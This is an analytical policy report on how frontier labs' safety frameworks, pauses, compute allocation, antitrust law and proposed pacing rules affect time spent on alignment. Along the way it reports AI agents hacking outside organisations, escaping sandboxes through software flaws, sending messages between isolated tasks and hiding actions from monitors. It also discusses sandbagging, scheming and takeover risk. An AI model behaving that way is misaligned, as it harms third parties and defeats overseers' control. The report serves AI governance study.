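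The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to rivals' actions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if another lab had already released a similar one. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's release happened, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and conclude that it isn't meaningfully adding to the danger.

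A leader can't use this clause as an excuse until someone else has released a comparable model. It mostly helps followers, who can point to whoever went first. The standard could fall a long way even if each lab remained slightly more careful than the last. For example, if the first lab met 80% of an ideal standard, the second could hold itself to 70% after a rival released a model at 60%.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

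OpenAI made a very different promise in its 2018 charter. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It suggests that OpenAI might make this switch when the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

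OpenAI's promise applies when it is behind, so it could be very useful to the lab in the lead. If Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI and five months ahead of Google, and OpenAI kept its promise, Anthropic could pause for up to five months instead of two without losing first place. It would also have OpenAI's researchers and computing power to help with alignment.

But OpenAI decides whether another lab is careful enough and close enough to success to qualify. A company that believes it is the safer lab will seldom decide that a rival qualifies. If both labs are within two years of success, it isn't clear which should stop. A leading lab would need a more specific agreement before it could safely plan a pause around OpenAI's promise.

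### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. A September 2025 revision called for internal safety reviews before large-scale use inside Google of models that had reached certain levels for automating AI research. These reviews at least cover the period before a release. But in an earlier revision that year, Google had warned that it might not adopt some of the measures unless other companies took similar ones. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

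Meta made a firmer promise in its 2025 framework. If it couldn't reduce a critical risk, it wrote, "we will stop development". Senior leaders would decide whether the risk was critical. The promise covered cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, so it wouldn't necessarily apply to a model that secretly sabotaged Meta's research. The model also had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not apply if a rival's model already made the same attack possible.

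xAI's 2025 framework did set a numerical limit for one form of misalignment. To be fit for deployment, a model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A number is harder to argue with than "significant", but this one left plenty of room for a dishonest model. It also governed deployment, so it wouldn't have made xAI stop developing a model that failed.

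### A three-month lead and an unresolved warning

Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead. Its newest model writes nearly all of the lab's code, though people still direct the research. The model is worse at alignment research than you'd expect from its other abilities, and two weeks of investigation haven't explained why. The table shows what each policy would require.

| Policy | Is the warning enough to require a halt in development? | What would require one |
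|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No | A highly capable model, a significant lead and no strong argument for safety |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No | A Critical capability without strong enough safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No | No automatic halt, though some models need a review before wide internal use |
| Meta, 2025 | No | A critical risk of misuse that Meta can't reduce |
| xAI, 2025 | No | No comparable rule, since the limit on lying governs deployment |

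OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance this lab suspects, but treats it as a subject for research and sets no level at which OpenAI has to stop. A scheming model might therefore do what the safety team fears without triggering a requirement to stop.

If the model improves until it can replace the lab's researchers, Anthropic would have to decide whether a rival three months behind will have such a model "soon". If so, the promise to delay never applies. If not, the length of the pause depends on what counts as a significant lead. Anthropic could defend a threshold of two months or one of two weeks. Assuming the rival keeps progressing at the leader's usual speed, the first would require a pause of up to one month, and the second a pause of up to about eleven weeks.

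The public might not learn what the lab chose until most or all of a three-month lead is gone. Anthropic publishes its main risk reports every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. When a risk report needs an outside review, the reviewers have another 30 days to comment.

OpenAI's 2025 rule would be stricter in this second case. A model that could fully automate AI research would be at the Critical level, and OpenAI would have to halt development until it had adequate safeguards, even if its rival was only two weeks behind. The clause about rivals would apply only if one of them had already developed or released a comparable model with weaker protection. But OpenAI would still decide which safeguards were adequate, and it has been rewriting the rule since August 2026.

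A policy could settle the case in advance. For example, it could require a lab with a lead of more than two months to stop capability training for six weeks after an unexplained warning, and to resume only with its trustees' approval. That would make the pause much harder to postpone, but it would also force the lab to stop for some false alarms and might discourage its staff from reporting warnings.

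Anthropic has found that precise rules can have other disadvantages. It used to require a full round of safety tests every three months, but in 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the deadlines were making teams rush their tests instead of improving them. Its six-week delay to pretraining in November 2026 was voluntary. Nolan reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but Anthropic alone will judge that progress.

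## What leading labs did with their time and resources in 2025 and 2026

Before the summer of 2026, labs mostly showed caution by holding back products. In July 2025, for example, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model since 2019 for more safety tests, and the company released it the following month. A year later, OpenAI paused some of its training. This was the first time it had stopped any part of AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta also announced pauses or delays.

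These cases are the best evidence of how a leading lab behaves when nothing forces its rivals to wait. But a lab can stop work for reasons that have little to do with alignment. For instance, it might need to repair its security, which takes time but doesn't help anyone learn whether its models have hidden goals.

### OpenAI's two pauses

When OpenAI found in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each project before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Smaller training runs continued, and customers could still use its existing products.

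OpenAI spent much of the pause on security. It isolated programs written by its models and cut riskier projects off from the internet. It also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

Some of the time went to alignment. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study how its models behaved and gather evidence that they were aligned. It also moved safety and alignment projects to the new secure systems first, while many other projects using its next model, Astra, waited. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described this as a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August,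 according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the pause. It had also developed a more powerful model despite the delays. Five days after the release, OpenAI revealed that this unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, Axios reported.

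The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company didn't announce the resumption until 23 October.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some used previously unknown software flaws to reach the live internet. Others found ways to send messages between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it found, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the resulting approach of training and testing models in offline environments.

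METR and Redwood Research had separately found other weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the groups hadn't checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

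Almost everything OpenAI has described from the September pause was security work. Better containment makes a misaligned model less dangerous and gives researchers a safer place to study one. But an 11-day search for escape routes can't show whether a model would try to use them.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had a similar problem that summer. It reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which its models practise) for several weeks. Pausing only the riskier environments would have allowed other training to continue.

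No incident prompted the pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November, and alignment was one of its two stated purposes. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic was revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to make its next models better aligned. These revisions are alignment work in the ordinary sense because they change what a model learns, whereas better security limits what the model can do.

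Security still took a large share of the effort. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and began requiring closely guarded computers for its most sensitive models.

UNN also reports that Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. This may have reduced Anthropic's lead more than delaying a product would have, because it limited how much the model could help build the next one. How much lead it lost would depend on how long the postponement lasted and what its staff could still do with the model.

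### Models that labs held back

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos for four months, but according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorized group got access on the day the company announced the model. Anthropic imposed the restriction to prevent misuse, though its researchers may have used some of those months to study the model's alignment.

Anthropic was holding back new models again in November. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* gives misuse as the reason, and Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic would hold the models back until its misuse filters improved. Meanwhile, Anthropic released updates to its best models, Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

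OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had more to do with alignment, because the worry was what the model might do without permission. OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. It spent some of its lead on alignment if it then postponed more capable models until it had corrected the behaviour. But if it used GPT-6.1 Astra to help build a successor, it gave up revenue and perhaps none of its lead.

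In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. A Muse model had broken into another company in August, after a mistake in setting up a cybersecurity test gave it internet access. Meta was behind the leading labs, so it was not using up a lead when it delayed the model.

Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, and KTVU's report on the incident does not mention a pause. Labs are more likely to announce a pause than a decision to continue, so a list of known pauses probably makes the industry look more cautious than it is.

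| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Duration | Position in the race | Lead spent on alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos | Hacking skills | General release | Internal development | About 4 months | Ahead, by Amodei's account | Little sign of it |
| OpenAI, July–August | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest run | Smaller training runs, existing products | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Close to Anthropic | Some |
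| Anthropic, summer | Claude hacked three organizations | Higher-risk training environments, external cyber tests | Other training | Several weeks | Close to OpenAI | Unclear |
| Meta, Muse | Safety and security concerns | A release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Behind | No lead to spend |
| OpenAI, September | Research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days | At or near the front | Little sign of it |
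| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behaviour | A release | Not disclosed | Open-ended | At or near the front | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November | None, by its own account | Pretraining, some releases, full internal use of one model | Smaller-scale research, updates to existing models | At least 6 weeks for pretraining | Ahead on one public index | Some |

### The share of people and computing power

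Labs can also put more resources into alignment without pausing, but they publish few figures on how much they devote to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks, informing the public about them, and advocating regulation. He didn't say how large the fraction was, and his description would cover lobbying as well as alignment research.

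Anthropic's transfer of staff in late 2026 is easier to measure. It involved around 150 people, including those still to move, or just under 3% of the company's roughly 5,300 staff. The share of its researchers and engineers must be higher, perhaps 7 or 8% if there were 2,000. But the new jobs were spread across alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. If each area got the same number, fewer than 40 people joined alignment, or about 0.7% of the company. The transfers added to existing teams, so these figures show the increase in safety staff, not the total.

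How labs divide their computing power is harder still to measure. Forecasters often assume that a leading lab uses about half of it for research and development and the rest to serve customers. In Gan's race model, half goes to capability research alone. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo suggested a law limiting research and development to 20%, which would have no effect unless labs now use more than that. None of these figures is an estimate of the share used for safety.

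OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. That is a large overhead for the monitored activity, but far less than 20% of the company's total computing power. For example, if a lab used half of its computing power for research and development, and two-fifths of that half to run models that need monitoring, the monitored activity would take 20% of the lab's total and monitoring would take another 4%.

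A lab could count that 4% as safety spending, though none of it is alignment research. The table continues the example with two invented figures, 1% of the total for alignment research and another 3% for safety training, such as teaching models to be honest and refuse dangerous requests.

| What counts as safety work | Share of all computing power | Share of research and development |
|---|---|---|
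| Alignment research only | 1% | 2% |
| Alignment research and monitoring | 5% | 10% |
| Alignment research, monitoring and safety training | 8% | 16% |

The same lab could therefore report any figure from 1% to 16%, depending on the definition. It just reaches the minimum for Plan D under the narrowest definition and seems close to the 20% that the companies promise in the Plan C story under the broadest. thezvi likes the idea of requiring labs to devote a minimum share of their computing power to alignment and safety, but notes that defining what that means is obviously difficult.

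In its best-known pledge, made in July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team on "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI much smarter than people. The team had four years to solve it. Because the pledge didn't cover computing power secured later, the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI added more. If OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold each year, the pledged amount would be 4% of the total after one year and less than 1% after two.

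The team apparently never got even that much computing power. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more and had never come close to providing the promised amount. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough. OpenAI then disbanded the team. In August, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had focused on the safety of very advanced AI remained.

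The pledge is more than three years old, and OpenAI's actions in 2026 suggest it now takes the risk more seriously. But the episode shows why a promised share is weak evidence of what a safety team gets. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power the team received and how the team used it.

### How much lead went to alignment

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, a six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if other research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even four times that estimate would be less than two weeks.

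These estimates measure different things. Amodei's six weeks is the delay to one training run. While Anthropic lacked the model it would otherwise have had, its lead could be up to six weeks shorter. The research it continued in the meantime should later recover some of that lead. Its customers might notice the whole delay, even if AI capable of fully automating research arrived only a few days later than it otherwise would have.

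Amodei says more generally that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but a commercial lead isn't necessarily a lead in capability. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI. This is only weak evidence that investors expected the delay to do little harm, because a stock index added the company the same day, which obliged some funds to buy.

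Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research might affect its lead more than the pretraining delay, because the wait applies to each new frontier model and its effects add up, while the pretraining delay happens only once. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic observed the wait throughout takeoff, AI that fully automated AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

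Four weeks is close to the five-week difference between Plan C and Plan D in Lifland's table. A lab that kept this rule might give up about as much time as he expects under Plan C without announcing a long pause. But Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and hasn't promised to keep it throughout takeoff. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals.

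OpenAI paused training twice, for a total of 25 days. If all its capability work had stopped on those days, it would have lost more than a quarter of a three-month lead. But much of its research continued through the first pause. If it progressed at half its usual speed over the 25 days, it lost about 12 days. If a quarter of the benefit was to alignment and the rest to security, OpenAI spent about three days of its lead on alignment. If half was to alignment, it spent about six. The fractions are guesses, and the estimates leave out the longer hold on OpenAI's largest run, which might add several days.

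OpenAI may not have had a lead, since public scores put it about level with Anthropic in June. That makes its willingness to stop more impressive in one way, because it risked falling behind. But Anthropic was also interrupting some of its own training that summer, which reduced the risk.

The record is therefore consistent with labs devoting a small amount of time to alignment. An estimate near zero would be too low, because OpenAI held back its largest run partly to gather evidence about alignment, and Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to improve alignment. But neither company has shown that it gave up a month of progress for alignment. The total would be much larger if it included security repairs and protection against misuse, especially if the four months of Mythos count.

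These pauses came while progress was accelerating. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the earlier speed, a lab that stopped for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

### Why takeoff could be different

Most of these pauses came after agents had broken into other organizations' systems, which the labs could hardly ignore. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. If a model secretly sabotaged alignment research, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, there would be no outside victim to complain.

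Subtler warnings seem to have had less effect. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. thezvi writes that for months OpenAI trained models that had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and that it discovered this only after the attack. During a fast takeoff, a delay that long could last longer than the lab's lead.

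Labs do sometimes stop before anyone outside has been harmed. In July, OpenAI described a model whose internal use it had paused. The model could work on a task for long periods and often looked for ways around the limits of its sandbox, the closed system it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic's November delay didn't follow an incident either.

Security repairs are also easier to finish than alignment work. OpenAI could send agents to look for a way out, close the routes they found, and then repeat the test. A lab that suspects scheming has no comparable test, so its executives can't tell when a pause will end and may be less willing to start one, particularly if a rival is a few weeks behind.

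Pausing will also mean giving up more progress as AI does more of the work. At 25 times today's speed, an 11-day pause would give up what now takes about nine months. The lab would lose no more than 11 days of lead to a rival moving at the same speed, but its executives might find nine months of progress much harder to give up.

A complete shutdown would also stop the AI systems doing the safety research. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. A lab in that position would want to stop capability research while its AI kept working on safety, as Anthropic's 14-day rule allows. The lab would then have to rely on the new model before anyone had finished checking it, or use an older, less capable one.

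Labs could become more willing to pause. Clear evidence of scheming would probably alarm executives more than a few hacks did, and practice should help too. In July, OpenAI had to review its research projects one by one to decide which could safely resume. A lab that had already sorted its projects by risk and moved its safety work to secure systems could stop the dangerous projects within hours and lose less time on everything else.

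## How pledges, antitrust law and domestic regulation would change the choice

A leading lab that pauses loses less of its lead if its rivals pause too. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of the second American lab, five months ahead of the third and eight months ahead of the best Chinese lab. All four normally progress at the same speed, and the leader wants to stop capability work for three months to investigate a suspicious model. The table shows where the leader would stand afterwards.

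| Who pauses for three months | Leader's position against the second lab | Against the third lab | Against the best Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 months ahead | 5 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
| The leader alone | 1 month behind | 2 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| The leader and the second lab | 2 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| All three American labs | 2 months ahead | 5 months ahead | 5 months ahead |

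The leader can do the same safety work in all three pauses. If it stops alone, it loses first place after two months. If the second lab also stops, the leader keeps its two-month lead, but the third lab catches up with the second. The leader could then pause for another three months and stay ahead only if both labs joined it.

A rival that merely slows down also helps. If the second lab worked at half speed, a three-month pause would use up a month and a half of the leader's lead and still leave the leader two weeks ahead.

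But the leader has to decide before it knows what the second lab will do. If the second lab agreed to stop and secretly carried on, the leader would end up a month behind, just as it would with no agreement. So a rival's promise helps the leader only if it covers development and somebody can check it.

### What the labs have pledged

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that lab employees published in July 2026, is a request to the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Its 1,171 signatories did not commit to slowing down or to anything else, so rivals have no pledge to check. John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but thezvi quotes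 it as expecting the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

The letter did lead others, including the AI Futures Project in August, to work out what pacing might involve. The White House and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this doesn't slow AI development.

In September, Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase for his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and proposed three steps. Labs would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was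 unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A leading lab that paused would gain little if its rivals held back only their releases.

Anthropic began to keep its promise in October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

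With that much access, METR could probably tell whether Anthropic had really postponed a large training run. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish some information, such as computing and training information, because it is commercially sensitive. An evaluator could examine such information and tell rivals that a pause was real without giving them the details, which would remove much of their doubt.

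SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, has less freedom than METR because it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that experts worry about the labs choosing their own reviewers. By October, OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research carry out a pilot review. thezvi welcomed both companies' promises of employee-like access but wrote after Amodei's November essay that they weren't fully delivering it, partly to protect trade secrets.

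The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, extends outside review to more of the industry. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. They pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and the Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Outsiders can check whether a company has appointed an auditor, but a company could do everything described in those reports and still develop AI as fast as it can.

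By December, the two leading labs had each slowed some of their own training, but neither had publicly promised to match a pause by the other. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Such a cap wouldn't give a lab extra time until AI had reached it.

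### Could labs legally agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, applies to agreements, so it doesn't cover a lab that decides by itself to pause. It prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", as a Lawfare article on safety collaboration explains. If Anthropic stopped training for three months because OpenAI had promised to do the same, the law might apply to their agreement.

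Courts treat the most plainly anti-competitive agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. If the court treated the slowdown as illegal per se, the labs couldn't defend it by arguing that it made AI safer.

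Even under the rule of reason, safety could be a difficult defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it blamed competition itself. Labs that agreed to pause would be making a similar argument if they said that racing makes AI less safe. No court has ruled on such a case, but labs might do better if they agreed to a short pause for specific tests, since customers can't sensibly compare products when even the makers don't know whether those products are safe.

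Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk for labs. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. By analogy, Anthropic could probably tell OpenAI how it had caught a model sabotaging research. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

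Current and former officials mostly think AI companies need no special exemption for safety work. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that the law already allows legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and that labs "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. These statements are more reassuring for labs that want to share tests than for a leading lab that thinks it can't risk a long safety pause unless its rival stops too.

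The usual ways of getting antitrust advice may not help in time. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and according to the American Action Forum, a think tank, they have asked for public comments on a replacement. A company can ask either agency to review a particular plan, but Just Security reports that this often takes months. A lab two months ahead could lose its lead while it waited. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research, but labs generally can't use its notification process without a formal contract. Holland & Knight also lists private lawsuits among the risks, so approval from the agencies might not be enough.

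Amodei therefore asked for a waiver. Reports differ on what it would cover. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) describes a narrow waiver that would let labs develop safety standards together, while *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes one that would let them discuss joint limits on the pace of development. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). A waiver that covered only standards would do little for the leader in the three-month example, because the leader needs the second lab to stop.

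The phrase in Koenig's title comes from the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that the largest labs might use safety rules to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to train more slowly would also save each lab a lot of money, and customers would wait longer for better models. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by approving only short pauses that outside evaluators monitor, and by forbidding labs to discuss prices or customers.

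Uncertainty about antitrust law may be preventing some useful promises. Another article in Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so. If two labs each published such a promise and then paused together, a court might have to decide whether they had made an agreement. Congress could avoid this problem by ordering every lab to slow down, because the labs would then be following a law instead of an agreement with one another.

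### What a law could require

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to pace frontier AI development in the US. The group thinks the government could impose a slowdown immediately, with very little preparation. It is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile by the time labs have an automated coder, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether such limits would already be worthwhile.

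The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that labs use only internally. The government could enforce it by making labs spend all their computing power running models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. Labs could still generate training data beforehand, and their staff could find cheaper ways to run existing models. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under other rules.

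Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability work. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so labs would have to publish most of the code and results from their safety share. A lab that cheated by using that share to improve its models would then be paying for research that helped its competitors. However, labs might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less relevant. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rule was working.

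The slowdown could be large. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, bringing the total to the equivalent of 10%. If labs had previously used half of their computing power for capability work, that would be a fifth of what they had before. Under the square-root rule used earlier, they would progress at about 45% of their former speed, and a one-year takeoff would last about two years and three months.

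This would also give the leader more time to pause on its own. If the second lab was two months behind and then slowed to 45% of its usual speed, it would need nearly four and a half months to catch up. A law could therefore more than double the time the leader could pause without being overtaken, even if it contained no rules about pauses.

The group's third proposal would let labs use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. At Epoch AI's average rate of progress, a nine-month-old model would be about 10 points behind the frontier, not quite as far behind as xAI's best public model was in June. The rule would have little effect if AI sped up research only slightly, and a much larger one if each new model made the next far easier to build. Sceptics of a fast takeoff could therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little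 effect. It would also give people nine months to catch a model like Agent-4 before the model could sabotage the design of its successor.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days works in a similar way. It is one of five principles he wants in federal law, and Mynavi News reports that an agency could extend the wait. If the effect is proportional to the length of the wait, Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's 14-day wait implies that Amodei's would delay full automation of AI research by 9 to 13 weeks. That would be just enough to meet the two-month minimum for Plan C+.

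The fourth option is a limit on risk, which the AI Futures Project would prefer to the other options if the government could run it well. Several outside groups with employee-level access would estimate each lab's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a lab above the limit would have to reduce its risk. It might stop using a suspicious model, adopt a safer but less efficient design, or slow down. This would give the leading lab a reason to do the most useful safety work rather than just wait.

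As an example, the group assumes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover. It suggests that the rules might lower that chance to about 40%, with a ceiling on risk that averages roughly 1% a month for each of three labs. Three labs that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would have a combined risk of about 42%. But the ceiling would probably also make the takeoff longer. Over 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60%, so the regulator would have to lower the ceiling to less than 0.6% a month to stay at 40%.

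Nobody can measure such a risk to within a percentage point, and labs would press the assessors to report a low number. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, a realistic worry after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Rules about computing power are harder to abuse this way because they apply the same percentages to every lab.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests a less demanding version of pacing. The government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to be dangerous and set a threshold for each. Labs that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. AI progress might still be much faster than it is today. For now, the institute recommends preparation, including at least $84 million a year for CAISI and work on technology for verifying what labs do with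 their chips.

### What existing laws and bills require

California's SB 53 is already in force, but it doesn't limit how fast labs can develop AI. It would require a lab to give up some of its lead only if the framework the lab publishes under the law promised a pause, and Anthropic made its promise to delay outside that framework. The maximum fine also equals only about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at its July to September 2026 rate.

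Amodei supports three measures in Congress, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, that are meant to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Such restrictions could lengthen America's lead over China, but they wouldn't make an American lab use any of that lead for safety. His five principles include limits on development, though in November the principles were still an outline for legislation. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may change the prospects for such a law.

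| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would a lab have to slow capability work? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Under way at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI | No |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only if the lab's own framework promised it |
| Chip export measures | Proposed | No |
| Amodei's 60–90 day wait | Outline for a law | Yes, after each major advance |
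| AI Futures Project: temporary pause | Proposed | Yes, almost completely |
| AI Futures Project: computing shares | Proposed | Yes, for as long as the shares applied |
| AI Futures Project: nine-month-old models | Proposed | Yes, if newer models would have sped up its research |
| AI Futures Project: risk ceiling | Proposed | Only if it couldn't reduce the risk in another way |

States could go further than California has. The AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of its proposals. But Congress could block stronger state rules by passing a weak federal law that overrides them. Amodei opposes this and wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

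### Would slowing American labs help China?

The main objection to all these proposals is that American law doesn't bind Chinese labs. In the opening example, a three-month pause by every American lab cuts the leading American lab's advantage over China from eight months to five. An eight-month pause would let a Chinese lab catch up. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. He rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

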